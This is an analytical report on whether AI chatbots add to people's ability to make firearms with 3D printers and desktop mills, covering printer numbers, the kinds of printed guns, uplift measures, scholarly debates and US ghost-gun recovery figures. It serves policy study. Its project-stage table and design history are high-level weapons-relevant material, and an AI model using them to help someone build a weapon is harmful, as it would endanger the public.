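# AI, desktop fabrication and who can make weapons

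## How weapons are made with desktop machines, and where AI comes in

Desktop fabrication means making physical parts with machines cheap and small enough for a home or small workshop. Its two main tools are the 3D printer, which builds an object in layers, and the small computer-controlled mill, which cuts one out of a solid block. Hobbyists, schools and small firms use them to make toys, prosthetic limbs, spare parts and film props. Some people also use them to make firearms, and armed groups have used them to make parts of drones and munitions.

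People made guns at home long before either machine existed. Moss, in *Gun-makers enhance 3D-printing technology*, places printed guns in a long history of craft-made weapons, which suit criminals because no state database lists them and their owners can throw them away. Schaufelbühl, Florquin and colleagues (2024), in *The emergence of 3D-printed firearms*, describe blacksmiths in Pakistan, the Philippines, China and West Africa who have made firearms for decades, relying on their own skill. Since 2013, anyone has been able to download a file in which someone else has done much of the skilled work and have a machine make the part. About ten years later, the public got chatbots built on language models, AI systems that learn from very large amounts of text. These chatbots can explain a process, draft a part, write code and suggest why something failed. The policy question is how much they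 add to what files and machines had already made possible.

Officials call the product a privately made firearm, meaning a gun made by someone other than a licensed manufacturer, usually without a serial number. Newspapers tend to call it a "ghost gun". The missing number matters because police use serial numbers to trace guns to their first buyers.

### From digital model to solid part

Every printed object starts as a digital model drawn in computer-aided design (CAD) software. A second program, the slicer, divides the model into horizontal layers and converts them into movement commands, which the printer's built-in software carries out. In the most common type of home printer, a hot nozzle melts plastic thread and lays it down layer by layer. *Printing Violence* (2025), a white paper from Everytown, a US group that campaigns for stricter gun laws, describes this process and notes that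 it is the same for a figurine as for a gun. The commands an ordinary printer receives don't indicate what the object is for, so proposals to block gun printing depend on extra software that can recognise shapes.

A computer-controlled (CNC) mill starts from the same sort of model but makes the part by cutting material away, with software turning the model into a path for a spinning cutter. The most important difference here is that a small mill can cut metal, while cheap printers work in plastic. Mills are also harder to use, because the user has to hold the workpiece firmly and choose the right tools. Even so, a Texas non-profit was selling a desktop machine for home gunmaking a decade ago. *The User-Friendly Gadget That Makes Untraceable AR-15s* (Morris, 2016) described it as usable by nearly anyone with basic technical skills. The idea of building a machinist's skill into a consumer product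 is therefore older than AI chatbots.

3D printers are now cheap and easier for beginners to use. Everytown puts the price of a reliable entry-level model at about $250, with a touch screen and automatic levelling that spare beginners the fiddliest adjustments. The number of printers is harder to establish. *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story, reports an estimate by the head of an industry association that the worldwide total had grown from about 30,000 in 2012 to over 3 million.

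The later figure is almost certainly too low. *China's 5 Million-Printer Export Year Signals Desktop AM at Scale* cites customs data showing that China exported 5.03 million printers in 2025 alone, 33% more than in 2024 and up from roughly 535,000 in 2017. Most were desktop machines that print plastic. Close to 2 million went to the United States and about 1 million to Germany. The growth rate implies that China exported some 8.8 million printers across 2024 and 2025.

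Sales data are consistent with this. Tom's Hardware, citing the market research firm CONTEXT, reported shipments of more than a million printers priced under $2,500 in the first quarter of 2025. CONTEXT's *Quarterly Global Industrial 3D Printer Shipments Surge* (2026) found that shipments were 39% higher a year later, which implies 1.4 million or more in that quarter. Shipments are not the same as machines in use, since some printers replace older ones and many go to "print farms" that run large numbers side by side. Still, the total in use is probably several times 3 million.

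### What people print

Plastic is poorly suited to the gun parts that must contain an explosion, but it often works well enough for the parts that mostly keep the others aligned. US law treats one component, the frame or receiver that houses the firing mechanism, as the firearm itself, and on many modern guns that component can be plastic. As a result, the part a home printer handles best is often the part the law controls most closely.

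Researchers usually distinguish three kinds of printed gun. In a fully printed gun, all the essential parts are plastic, except for small parts such as a firing pin. A hybrid is largely printed but uses ordinary metal hardware where strength matters. In a kit-completed gun, the maker prints only the frame or receiver and buys the other gun parts from commercial sellers. Kit-completed guns are the most common type in the United States, according to Everytown, because buyers there can get those other parts without a background check. Hybrids matter more in Europe and elsewhere, where the law also controls other gun parts, because a hybrid doesn't need them.

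A conversion device is a small part that makes a semi-automatic gun, which fires once per pull of the trigger, fire automatically. It cannot shoot by itself, but the ATF, the US federal agency that regulates firearms, counts it as a privately made firearm because federal law treats it as a machine gun. The agency's definition also covers guns built from commercially sold kits, though the law on kits is unsettled. TechSpot's *Judge says ATF cannot decide when a piece of 3D-printed plastic legally* (2026) reports an injunction that blocks parts of the federal rule for certain plaintiffs.

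The best count of designs comes from *Investigating the availability of 3D-printed firearm designs on the clear web* (Schaufelbühl, Szwed and colleagues, 2023), a study by forensic scientists at the University of Lausanne and their co-authors. The team logged 2,133 entries on openly accessible websites between the start of 2021 and April 2023. Many were duplicates or cosmetic variants. Grouping these left over 750 distinct kit-completion designs, about 170 hybrids and about 85 fully printed guns. The team found that reliability, complexity, cost and the skill the maker needs all rise from fully printed guns to hybrids to kit-completed guns.

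The skill ranking may already be out of date for hybrids, since Everytown describes recent designs as easier to assemble than earlier ones. Sources also label guns differently. Moss, for example, uses "hybrid" for any gun that mixes printed and conventional parts, including one with a printed pistol frame, which the Lausanne team would class as kit completion. Counts of hybrids from different authors are comparable only if they define the term the same way.

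In May 2013 the American activist Cody Wilson published the files for the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol, with a video of himself firing it. Police agencies that tested the gun concluded that it could work and that it endangered the shooter as well as the target. It broke after a few shots, and Everytown calls it more a theoretical threat than a practical one. Even so, people had downloaded the files more than 100,000 times by Moss's account, and a long legal fight over them followed. Designers then stopped trying to make guns entirely of plastic and used metal for the parts under stress. The best-known result was a semi-automatic hybrid published in 2020, and improved versions soon followed. In 2024, Schaufelbühl and colleagues described a decade's progress from single-shot guns that exploded to semi-automatic and even fully automatic ones. Nearly all of this progress came before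 chatbots were in wide use.

### The stages of a project, and where a chatbot fits

Printing is only one stage in making a weapon. The table outlines the whole sequence and what a language model might contribute at each stage.

| Stage | What it involves | What a language model can offer | What is left to the person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Design | Choosing or drawing the parts | Explanations, draft models, code that generates shapes | Judging whether the design is sound |
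| Materials and bought components | Getting what the machine cannot make | Help finding and comparing suppliers | Paying, taking delivery, leaving a trail |
| Machine work | Running the printer or mill | Help with software, diagnosis of faults | Setting up, watching, finishing by hand |
| Assembly | Fitting the parts together | Explanations of how parts relate | The fitting and adjusting |
| Testing | Learning whether it works, and keeps working | A reading of results the person reports | The trial, and the risk of injury |
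| Ammunition or explosive | Obtaining the part that does the damage | General explanation, where safeguards allow | Getting hold of it and handling it |
| Use | Employing the weapon | Research and planning | The act itself |

"Safeguards" here means the training, filters, monitoring and account rules that developers use to stop an AI system from giving harmful help. They limit what the third column describes more in some products than in others.

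How much AI helps depends on the project and the stage of the work. Someone who copies a published gun skips most of the design stage, so an AI system that can draw parts saves that person little work. It could save much more for someone who wants a part that nobody has published. Printer makers are already promoting AI design tools for harmless reasons. ChiTu Systems, which supplied the Chinese export figures, lists such tools for new users among the main trends in consumer printing. In October 2026 Wilson announced what he called the first AI-made gun. Hawking (2026), in *Notorious 3D-Printed Gun Activist Debuts 'AI That Can Generate Guns'*, relays a firearms historian's criticism that the trigger guard looked unfinished and left the trigger exposed. Wilson had more than a decade of experience with printed guns, so an odd-looking gun that fires is weak evidence either way about what a novice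 could do with such a tool.

Chatbots may prove more useful for diagnosing faults. Prints fail often and for ordinary reasons, and a beginner may not know what to search for. A chatbot can suggest causes from a vague description or a photograph. However, it relies on what the user reports, and a user who cannot tell which details matter may omit an important one.

Many printers accept jobs over a home network, so an AI agent, a language model that can operate other software, could in principle prepare a file and start the machine. A person still has to load material, clean up the part, fit it to others and find out whether the result holds together.

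Desktop machines contribute almost nothing at the ammunition stage. Cartridges are easy to buy where shops sell them freely, but where the law restricts them, getting them may be the hardest part of the project. Desktop machines are similarly limited with munitions. People in Ukraine have printed fins for grenades that drones drop, but a printed fin is harmless without the grenade.

### Uplift, baseline and tacit knowledge

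Uplift is how much more a person achieves with an AI system than with the other resources already available. The baseline is what the same person could do without the AI system, for example with the internet alone. A bicycle makes the point as well as a gun. Suppose 100 people who have never repaired one try to cure slipping gears with the help of manuals, videos and hobby forums, and 50 succeed. Another 100 have all of that plus a chatbot, and 60 succeed. (These numbers are invented.) *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes a ratio for such comparisons:

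U = performance with AI ÷ performance of the human alone

Here U is 60/50, or 1.2, and a value of 1.0 would mean that the chatbot made no difference. If the comparison group had no manual or internet and only 10 succeeded, U would be 6, even though the chatbot was no better. U therefore depends on what "alone" includes. Almost nobody repairs a bicycle without the internet, so 1.2 is the right figure.

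The ratio has no units, so it can be used to compare quite different tasks. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* also offers a stricter version, which divides by the performance of the human alone or the AI alone, whichever is better. For physical work the two versions usually give the same result, because a chatbot can't do a task like repairing a bicycle on its own.

A ratio can also obscure a task's bottleneck, the step that limits whether the whole task gets done. The bicycle repair has three steps: finding the fault, getting the right part, and fitting and adjusting it. If novices manage these with probabilities of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7, and the steps are independent, their chance of finishing is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7, or about 50%. A chatbot that raises only the first probability, from 0.8 to 0.96, raises the total to about 60%, so U = 1.2. If the probability for fitting and adjusting were 0.07 instead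 of 0.7, that step would be the bottleneck. The chatbot would still give U = 1.2, but it would add only about one repaired bicycle per 100 attempts, from about 5 to about 6, instead of ten.

This is a good reason to measure each step separately. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues for using several well-defined measures of success during hands-on work instead of a single test of whether uplift occurred. It also urges researchers to record how people use the AI system.

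Organisations use the word "uplift" differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) compares their usage. The research institute RAND applies it to any gain in human performance from access to AI. The UK's AI Safety Institute ties it to harmful tasks that bad actors might carry out. OpenAI rarely used the term, and when it did, it meant the improvement of one model version over another, with no human in the comparison. A policymaker who reads that a model "provides uplift" therefore needs to know who improved, at what, and compared with what. The same paper notes that the word presumes a gain, although a trial can also find that AI made people perform worse, which can happen when it confidently gives bad advice.

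Tacit knowledge is skill that people gain through practice or from a teacher and find hard to pass on in writing. For example, a mechanic can feel when a bolt is tight enough and one more turn would strip the thread. A chatbot can describe that feeling, but a novice still has to learn to recognize it, probably by overtightening some bolts.

People do not always gain lasting skill from AI help, either. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), participants did better while they had an AI assistant but showed no reliable advantage afterward. Those who scored higher with the assistant tended to score lower without it (a correlation of −0.307 among 97 people). Assisted participants still rated their success in the unassisted round more highly than the comparison group rated its own. These results are evidence against the idea that chatbots train gunsmiths,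 but much weaker evidence against the idea that they help with a single project, since a builder can keep using the chatbot from start to finish.

### What the baseline already contains

Plenty of material on printing guns is available without AI, and most of it predates useful chatbots. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The Lausanne team, which collected data until April 2023, recorded a large surge in publications in 2021 and 2022. A typical download included manufacturing instructions, images and videos along with the model files.

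Designers share unfinished files with an online community, whose members test and criticise them before release. One forum that Schaufelbühl and colleagues followed had around 74,000 members in early 2023. Experienced members help newcomers with failed builds, much as a chatbot might, but with the advantage of having built the weapons themselves. Everytown cites one site's claim of more than 15,000 downloads for a hybrid pistol and more than 11,000 for a conversion device. Many people who download a file never make anything, but these self-reported figures give some idea of how many people had the instructions without any help from AI.

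A fair trial of chatbots gives the comparison group the open internet. Comparing chatbot users with people who have nothing would credit the chatbot with help that the internet also provides. But a fair comparison has become harder to arrange. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that people in a comparison group may quietly use AI anyway, and that models can change while a study is running.

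AI can still provide some uplift. Public instructions help only people who find them, choose well among hundreds of variants and are willing to ask strangers beginners' questions. A chatbot answers immediately and privately, in the user's own language and at the user's level, so some people who would have given up on a forum might persist with it. However, the main commercial chatbots have safeguards against such requests, while forum members share their designs freely. For someone copying a popular design, the potential uplift seems small and comes mostly from patient help with troubleshooting. It is likely to be larger where no community has already solved the problem, as with a new part, an unusual machine or an unpublished device.

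## Three views of what limits home weapon-making

People who study home-made weapons mostly agree that instructions are easy to find. They disagree about what still stops most people who want to make a weapon, and therefore about how much AI could change. Some think the barriers are falling and that AI removes one of the last of them by giving a lone person help that used to require a teacher or an accomplice. Others think the main barriers are physical and organisational, so advice does little to lower them. A third view is that free designs and the hobbyists who test them had already brought the barriers down before chatbots arrived. Some writers hold parts of more than one view.

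### The barrier is falling

Audrey Kurth Cronin, a scholar of terrorism and security, makes the broadest argument. In *Power to the People* (2020), she argued that robotics, 3D printing, autonomous systems and AI were giving ordinary people means of violence that states had once monopolised, and that states were failing to curb their spread.

Cronin's *Terrorist Innovation in the Digital Age* distinguishes closed from open technological revolutions. Nuclear weapons and radar came from a closed revolution. They required a lot of capital, were hard to develop and stayed classified, so governments and scientific elites could restrict them. In an open revolution, technology spreads through ordinary commerce to hobbyists and consumers as well as professionals. Cronin dates the current open revolution to the 1990s, when the US government began sharing technologies, including the internet, that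 had grown out of decades of publicly funded research.

Cronin's historical parallel is dynamite, a commercial product that spread around the world in the late nineteenth century. Mass-market newspapers spread at about the same time and gave attackers an audience. Cronin holds technologies like dynamite responsible for the birth of modern terrorism. She concludes that conflict can change when more people can take part in it, even if none of them has a better weapon than an army. She argues that small groups can now mobilise supporters, project power and combine complex systems, which together used to take a national army.

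Cronin acknowledges that most terrorists still use familiar weapons, including vehicles and knives. Her claim is about the trend, and other scholars disagree about how well founded that claim is. In a review of her book, *Roundtable XII-14* (Law, Avant and colleagues, 2021), the historian of terrorism Randall Law thought it the best widely available work on terrorism and technology. The political scientist Deborah Avant was less persuaded by its theory. The features that Cronin thinks make a technology dangerous include low cost, ease of use, portability and having many uses. Avant pointed out that almost all of them also make a technology useful for innovation and other good purposes.

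This objection limits what the theory can predict. Home printers are cheap, easy to use and good for many things, and people have bought millions of them, mostly for harmless purposes. To predict how many owners will make weapons, the theory would also have to explain who wants a weapon and what alternatives they have.

Cronin's book also came out before chatbots. It supports the idea that cheap technology can spread violence, but it can't show that AI advice adds much to what printers and free files already do. Someone who thinks open designs explain the whole change could accept nearly all of her argument.

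In *From Filament to Firepower* (2026), Travis Veillon makes a narrower argument about insurgents. Veillon is a former US Marine infantryman who works for the Army Corps of Engineers, and he was writing in a personal capacity. He argues that armed groups used to depend on smugglers, foreign sponsors and captured stockpiles, but printers and shared designs now let them replace some of what they lose. If an army seizes fifty guns from a group that relies on smuggling, the group has fifty fewer until the next shipment. A group with its own workshop and the necessary inputs can make fifty more, though this takes time and materials. Veillon concludes that a government can misjudge its opponent's strength if it relies on counts of seized weapons. His main case is Myanmar, where resistance fighters short of factory-made arms have used printed guns in combat.

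Veillon writes that printed guns do not displace conventional arms trafficking at scale, and that their users are mostly highly motivated groups with little access to other weapons. He also describes problems with durability, quality control and ammunition, and notes that the discovery of a workshop can expose a whole network. He argues that insurgents can manage with imperfect weapons when they can't get better ones. That seems right for a group with members, safe houses and a war to fight, but we can infer much less from it about a person working alone in a country where other weapons are available.

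Uri Klempner, who works at the AI trust and safety company Alice, makes the argument about AI itself. *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability* (Klempner, 2026) starts from research on people who planned or carried out terrorist attacks alone from 1990 to 2012, which classed 52.9% of them as socially isolated. Such people have nobody to share the work or correct their mistakes. Klempner notes that nearly half of lone actors already consult manuals, but a manual can't explain why a particular attempt failed. An AI model may be able to, and in that sense it can act as a partner or mentor.

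Klempner's example of the problem is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with sarin in 1995. The cult had resources and plenty of motivation but still failed frequently, which he attributes to a lack of tacit knowledge. He agrees with many sceptics that this is the bottleneck, but unlike them, he thinks a chatbot can relieve it.

The example fits poorly with the part of his argument about isolation, because Aum Shinrikyo was an organisation whose members could consult one another. A chatbot would have had to provide something that a well-funded group could not provide for itself, which is harder than keeping an isolated person company. Klempner's subject is chemical, biological and explosive weapons, where failures are harder to diagnose than a bad print.

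*Overlooking the obvious* (2026), an opinion article in Breaking Defense, warns that officials and AI companies may be so worried about engineered plagues and nuclear bombs that they miss more probable kinds of AI-assisted attack. If that is right, AI could do more harm by giving many people a little help with ordinary weapons than by giving a lot of help with a weapon that almost nobody can build.

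### Physical limits hold

The classic case for scepticism comes from research on nuclear weapons. In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that bomb design depends heavily on tacit knowledge, which experienced designers pass on to new ones. They reasoned that if design work stopped for long enough, the weapons would be partly "uninvented", and a later generation would have to redo much of the work even if it had the documents.

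According to their account in The Independent, the physicists of the Manhattan Project expected that producing plutonium or enriched uranium would be difficult, but that turning it into a bomb would be straightforward. Edward Teller recalled that Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised him not to join the Los Alamos laboratory because its work would be too easy. Los Alamos eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them for engineering tasks that the physicists had underestimated. Some of the world's best theorists could not tell from the theory how hard the bomb would be to make, and a novice reading a fluent plan from a chatbot is in a much worse position to judge.

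Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley makes a similar argument about state efforts to develop biological weapons in her 2014 book, *Barriers to Bioweapons*, which treats organisation as an obstacle alongside expertise. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti 2025) draws on her work to explain why troubleshooting is hard. A person has to notice that something has gone wrong, work out the cause, and know what to change. Following the instructions more carefully is not enough, because they are written for the case where each step works.

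Expertise is also only one requirement for a weapon. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, lists some of what a state needs for a nuclear weapon: enriched uranium or plutonium, scientists, computing power, processing plants, money, a test site, and institutions that can manage a large construction project. An AI system might replace some of the scientists' advice, but it can't replace the uranium or the plants. A home-made gun requires far less, but its maker still needs some physical goods that the law may control. Veillon, who thinks the barriers are falling, recommends that governments pay attention to primers and propellants, the parts of a cartridge that ignite and burn. He also thinks home production of ammunition is becoming more feasible, so he expects such controls to slow people down more than stop them.

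The way terrorist groups operate can also limit their use of technology. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a July 2026 report from a US think tank, says these groups are often conservative because they have few resources, they work under intense pressure, and a failed experiment can destroy them. The report says AI may empower individual terrorists, but it predicts a more restrained overall effect than pessimists fear. According to Asia Times, the report's central argument is that AI makes existing tactics cheaper, faster and easier, and may not create a new kind of terrorism.

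If difficulty is what makes most people give up, making existing tactics easier could bring in many more attackers. Terrorists also cannot be relied on to keep to familiar tactics. Broekaert and Clarke, writing about AI and the Islamic State, say the debate over what leads terrorists to innovate and adopt technology is unsettled.

The evidence from nuclear and biological programmes applies only partly to guns. The Manhattan Project was making something that nobody had made before, whereas someone who copies a printed gun follows a design that others have tested, on a machine built for beginners. Righetti notes that many claims about tacit knowledge in biology rest on examples from the 1980s and 1990s, and that tools have since become simpler. Ouagrham-Gormley answers that new technology can require new skills. Both points hold for desktop fabrication. Automatic levelling has removed a skill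 that early printer owners had to learn, but a small mill still requires several. The tacit-knowledge argument is therefore fairly weak for a popular printed gun and much stronger for metal parts, munitions and unpublished designs.

How much a chatbot can help also depends on which kind of knowledge is missing. Righetti discusses knowledge that its owners keep secret, details that go unwritten because they are tedious to write out and expert readers don't need them, and manual skill, which words convey badly. A chatbot can easily expand a terse instruction into something a beginner can follow, but it can do little about a fault the user has missed, and less about a user who presses too hard. When Klempner writes that a model may remove the bottleneck, he is mostly talking about diagnosis. MacKenzie and Spinardi were more concerned with judgement and skill that people acquire by doing the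 work, so both views could be right.

### Open designs and their communities made the change

No prominent advocate argues that open designs deserve the credit, but most of the case for that view comes from the history of printed guns. They had gone from a fragile single-shot pistol to semi-automatic hybrids before ChatGPT appeared, so chatbots can't explain that progress. If chatbots have had a large effect, it should show up as a change in the years since.

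In Veillon's account, the earlier progress came from hobbyists and loose collectives who revised their designs to rely less on factory-made gun parts and more on printed parts and common hardware. Their online groups resembled open-source software projects more than traditional gunsmithing, with members tracking versions and solving one another's problems. Writing in April 2026, Veillon considers the capability to be growing quickly, and he never mentions AI. The omission proves little, but it suggests that an account of this progress can leave out AI without an obvious gap.

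Community members test designs before release, so everyone who downloads the final version benefits from their trials without repeating them. A file can therefore pass on some of the results of practice, but not the skill. A chatbot has no test results of its own, and much of its advice on a popular design probably comes from what hobbyists have already written, so on this view AI is a more convenient way to search the forum.

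Open instructions for making weapons are much older than the files. Law discusses Ann Larabee's 2015 history of popular weapons manuals, which describes how openly published handbooks made dynamite and other technologies developed for peaceful purposes available to violent people. If handbooks have circulated for so long and attacks have remained rare, access to information can't be the main limit. This counts against expecting a large effect from AI, but it also raises doubts about how much the files changed. The reply has to be that a file does more than a handbook because a machine can carry out part of it.

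The view has other weaknesses. The isolated people who worry Klempner may be the least willing to ask a forum for help, and no community can help with a device it has never worked on.

AI could also help people indirectly, through the community. Suppose an AI tool lets one experienced designer finish a gun design in half the time, or fix a weakness that had defeated earlier attempts, and 10,000 people download the result. AI has then helped all of them, although only the designer used it. An experiment that compared novices with and without a chatbot would miss this effect, because both groups could download the improved file. So even a good trial that found no benefit to novices would not rule out that AI was making home-made weapons better.

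### How the same help can look large or small

Some of the disagreement comes from arithmetic. Suppose a project has four steps, and a person has chances of 0.5, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.8 of succeeding at them. These numbers are invented and describe no real weapon. As with the bicycle repair, if the steps are independent, the chance of finishing is the product of all four:

0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.036

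The table shows what happens when AI improves the first step a great deal, when it improves every step by a fifth, and when one step is impossible.

| Case | Calculation | Chance of finishing | Successes per 1,000 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.8 | 3.6% | 36 |
| AI raises the first step to 0.95 | 0.95 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.8 | 6.8% | 68 |
| AI raises every step by a fifth | 0.6 × 0.36 × 0.36 × 0.96 | 7.5% | 75 |
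| AI raises the first step, but the third is impossible | 0.95 × 0.3 × 0 × 0.8 | 0% | 0 |

People who think the barrier is falling can point out that AI has roughly doubled the chance of success, while sceptics can point out that the gain is three or four percentage points and that more than nine attempts in ten still fail. Both descriptions are accurate. The effect on public safety depends on how many people try. Raising the success rate of the first step produces about one extra success every three years if there are ten attempts a year, and about 320 extra successes a year if there are 10,000.

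Modest help with every step does slightly more here than near-perfect help with one, because the improvements multiply (1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 ≈ 2.07). This favours general-purpose chatbots over specialised tools, but only if the chatbots can help at every step, including the physical ones.

Because the chances multiply, a law that halves the chance of success at any one step also halves the chance of finishing. It would cut 6.8% to 3.4%, slightly below the figure without AI. If one step is impossible, help with the others makes no difference, which is the strongest argument for controlling materials. But in practice few steps are impossible for everyone, since a component that one person can't get may be on sale in the next country.

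The model leaves out two important things. First, people can try again. If someone gets three tries at each of the two middle steps, with a 0.3 chance of success per try, the chance of passing each step rises to about 0.66 and the chance of finishing the project to about 17%. That is a bigger gain than AI provides anywhere in the table, so persistence may matter more than better instructions.

Second, someone who passes one step is usually more likely to pass the next. Righetti points out that treating steps as independent makes the overall chance look too low, since a person who has passed several hard steps is probably more capable than average. In a hypothetical two-step project, a quarter of the people who try are skilled and have a 0.9 chance of passing each step. The rest are novices with a 0.1 chance. The average chance at each step is 0.3, so treating the steps as independent gives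 a 9% chance of finishing. The true figure is 21%, and nearly all of those who finish are skilled.

Now suppose that AI doubles novices' chance at each step to 0.2 and does not help skilled people. The average chance per step rises to 0.375, so the independent model predicts that the share who finish will rise from 9% to 14%. The true share rises from 21% to about 23%. Each novice becomes four times as likely to finish, from 1% to 4%, but the total number who finish rises by only about a tenth. A trial that recruited only novices would correctly report a large uplift for them, but estimating the effect on the number of weapons would also require knowing how many skilled people were already making them.

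### The attrition argument

Klempner also has an argument about who keeps trying. He writes that each time the effort needed to advance a plot doubles, roughly half of the would-be attackers drop out. Each failure adds to the effort, so a mentor who prevents failures keeps more people going. As a formula, if N people are willing to put in at least one month of work, the number willing to put in t months is:

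N(t) = N ÷ t

If 100 people are still working after one month, 50 remain after two months, 25 after four and about 12 after eight. If AI turned an eight-month project into a four-month one, twice as many people would keep working to the end. If AI also doubled each person's chance of success, the number of finished weapons would quadruple. But this estimate counts some of the benefit twice, because avoiding failures is one of the main ways to shorten the work.

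The rule applies to total effort, and AI may save only part of it. Suppose the eight months consist of two months of reading and planning and six of hands-on work. If AI eliminates the reading and planning, the project still takes six months, and about 17 people persist instead of 12 or 13, a rise of a third. Physical work limits the gain from AI in this example, even though no step is impossible.

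The rule probably comes from Righetti, whose 2025 report for the research organisation GovAI contains a very similar one. He wanted to estimate how long people would persist in trying to make a biological weapon. He had no direct data, so he fitted a curve to several kinds of rough evidence:

- A survey asked biosecurity experts and skilled forecasters how many lone attackers would keep going for various lengths of time.
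- A researcher, Rose Hadshar, judged from public reporting how long 27 past plots had taken. Of these, 13 involved chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and 14 were lone-actor plots, mostly with explosives.
- Righetti estimated how much effort was implied by behaviours that other researchers had recorded among lone-actor terrorists, such as training with firearms.
- As a sanity check, he looked at how long people stick with diets, New Year's resolutions and online courses.

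Nobody has measured the rule. It is a reasonable summary of expert guesses, a few case histories and some loose analogies. Righetti is open about this, and suggests that anywhere from 35% to 70% of people might remain after each doubling of time. On those figures, halving the time needed would multiply the number who persist by 1.4 to 2.9. Klempner presents the rule without this range and applies it to extremists in general.

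The case histories fit the rule only loosely. Under the rule, three-quarters of plotters should drop out between three months and twelve, because the time doubles twice. The share of plots still going fell by half, from 46% to 23%, among the 13 with unconventional weapons, and by about nine-tenths, from 67% to 7%, among the lone-actor plots. With so few plots, two or three cases could account for much of the difference.

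The evidence is also biased in both directions. Many of the plots ended because police arrested someone, which makes the plotters look less persistent than they were. But people who lost interest after a few weeks rarely appear in any record, so plotters in general look more persistent.

Righetti starts from much the same curve but thinks AI would probably have to help a great deal before it made much difference. Most novices would stop within three to six months, but by his forecasters' estimates most successes would come from people who kept working for a year or more. Saving a few weeks would not get the typical quitter to the end. Klempner treats a project as a fixed amount of work, so any saving lets more people finish. Righetti assumes the chance of success is very low at first and rises with time, so AI would have to shorten the work enough for people who quit early to succeed before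 they stop.

An example from Righetti shows how a large speed-up could do this. Of ten people, eight are willing to work for one month and two for three months. One month allows a single attempt, with a 10% chance of success. Three months allow three attempts, with a 50% chance overall. The expected number of successes is 8 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.8. If AI lets everyone fit three attempts into the first month, the expected number rises to 10 × 0.5 = 5. The example assumes that people learn from their failures, since three unrelated attempts at 10% each would give only a 27% chance. It is uncertain whether they would learn as much in a rushed month with a chatbot.

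It is unclear how well any of this applies to home-made guns. Righetti's curve starts at one month of effort, and someone copying a popular printed design may need less. Righetti also suggests that people may be unwilling to persist with biological weapons because easier weapons are available, and the same could be true of home-made guns. Where an attacker can buy a gun or use a vehicle, someone who gives up on printing a gun may still attack, and someone who finishes one with AI's help might have attacked anyway.

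If the rule is even roughly right, it also supports imperfect controls, because doubling the effort should halve the number of people who persist. Klempner uses this reasoning to defend safeguards on commercial AI systems, even though anyone can download an open-weight model and run it outside the developer's control. He argues that these models are less capable and that switching to one takes work, which could itself double the effort. Veillon similarly wants governments to make design networks and supplies harder to access, because he doubts that they can stop either completely. It would be inconsistent to use attrition as a reason to fear AI and then dismiss every control that a determined person could get around.

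### Where the views part

The three views lead to different predictions on five questions that evidence can address. The table lists these predictions as each view's supporters would probably state them.

| Question | The barrier is falling | Physical limits hold | Open designs made the change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do home-made weapons work without AI? | Some do, and many more people could make them with help | Simple ones do, but demanding ones usually fail | Yes, and they were improving before chatbots |
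| Can AI design parts that work? | Increasingly, including parts that nobody has published | It can draw them, but only making and testing them shows whether they work | Sometimes, but few people need it to, because tested designs are free |
| Does AI help novices finish? | Yes, by diagnosing failures and keeping people going | Only a little, because hands-on steps decide the outcome | Only a little more than files and forums do |
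| Do attackers use AI? | Yes, especially people with nobody else to ask | Some do, but it seldom decides whether they succeed | Some do, but most of the help comes from downloaded designs |
| Can any control point hold? | Safeguards and other friction can reduce the number who persist | Yes, if it covers materials that people can't easily replace | Controls on files can't, though controls on physical parts might |

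## Home-made firearms: what has been built and used

People were building and firing home-made guns in large numbers before capable chatbots existed, and what they managed then is the baseline for judging any claim about AI. The evidence comes mainly from US police counts, prosecutions of extremists, and the civil war in Myanmar. All of it is partial. For example, police count only the guns they find, and prosecutions cover only people who were caught.

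### What US police recover

US police recovered and reported 92,702 suspected privately made firearms between 2017 and 2023, according to the US Justice Department. The yearly number rose from 1,629 to 27,490. The Department links nearly 1,700 homicides to these guns.

The total includes different kinds of gun, and ABC News noted when it reported the figures in June 2026 that they don't show how many were 3D-printed. The total may also include some conversion devices, since the ATF's definition covers home-made ones. *Ghost Guns and Crime*, a comparison of two California cities, notes that very little is known about the types of home-made gun police recover. According to the ATF, it is difficult to know how many of these guns people are making, because the guns have no identifying marks and their makers need not keep records. Recoveries can rise because people are making more guns, but also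 because officers have become better at recognising them and sending them for tracing.

Home-made guns are still a small share of the guns police handle. Weingarten (2025), in *ATF Data Reveals PMFs Account for a Fraction of Firearm Traces*, an article on a gun-rights group's website, puts them at 5.4% of all guns traced in 2023. Weingarten also calculates that they were involved in 1.5% of gun homicides from 2017 to 2023. That figure is probably too low, because the calculation appears to count every gun homicide, including those where police never found the weapon. More recent figures suggest a similar share in New York City, where the NYPD (2026) seized 2,109 guns between January and early June 2026, of which more than 100, or about 5%, were ghost guns.

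Most of the national rise seems to have come from kits. In five years of data that Everytown obtained from 17 cities, recoveries of guns made with Polymer80 products rose from zero in 2017 to 757 in 2021. Polymer80 was then the largest seller of ghost-gun kits and parts. In Baltimore, it was the most common maker of recovered crime guns, ahead of every conventional manufacturer. CBS News also reports that police recover far fewer printed guns than guns made from mail-order kits.

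Chatbots can't explain the often-quoted sixteen-fold rise in recoveries of home-made firearms since 2017, because about 99% of the increase had happened by the end of 2022, a month after ChatGPT appeared. Smoking Gun, an advocacy website, cites an ATF total of 54,722 recoveries for 2022 and 2023 together. Subtracting the 27,490 for 2023 leaves about 27,200 for 2022, so the number grew by only about 1% in 2023.

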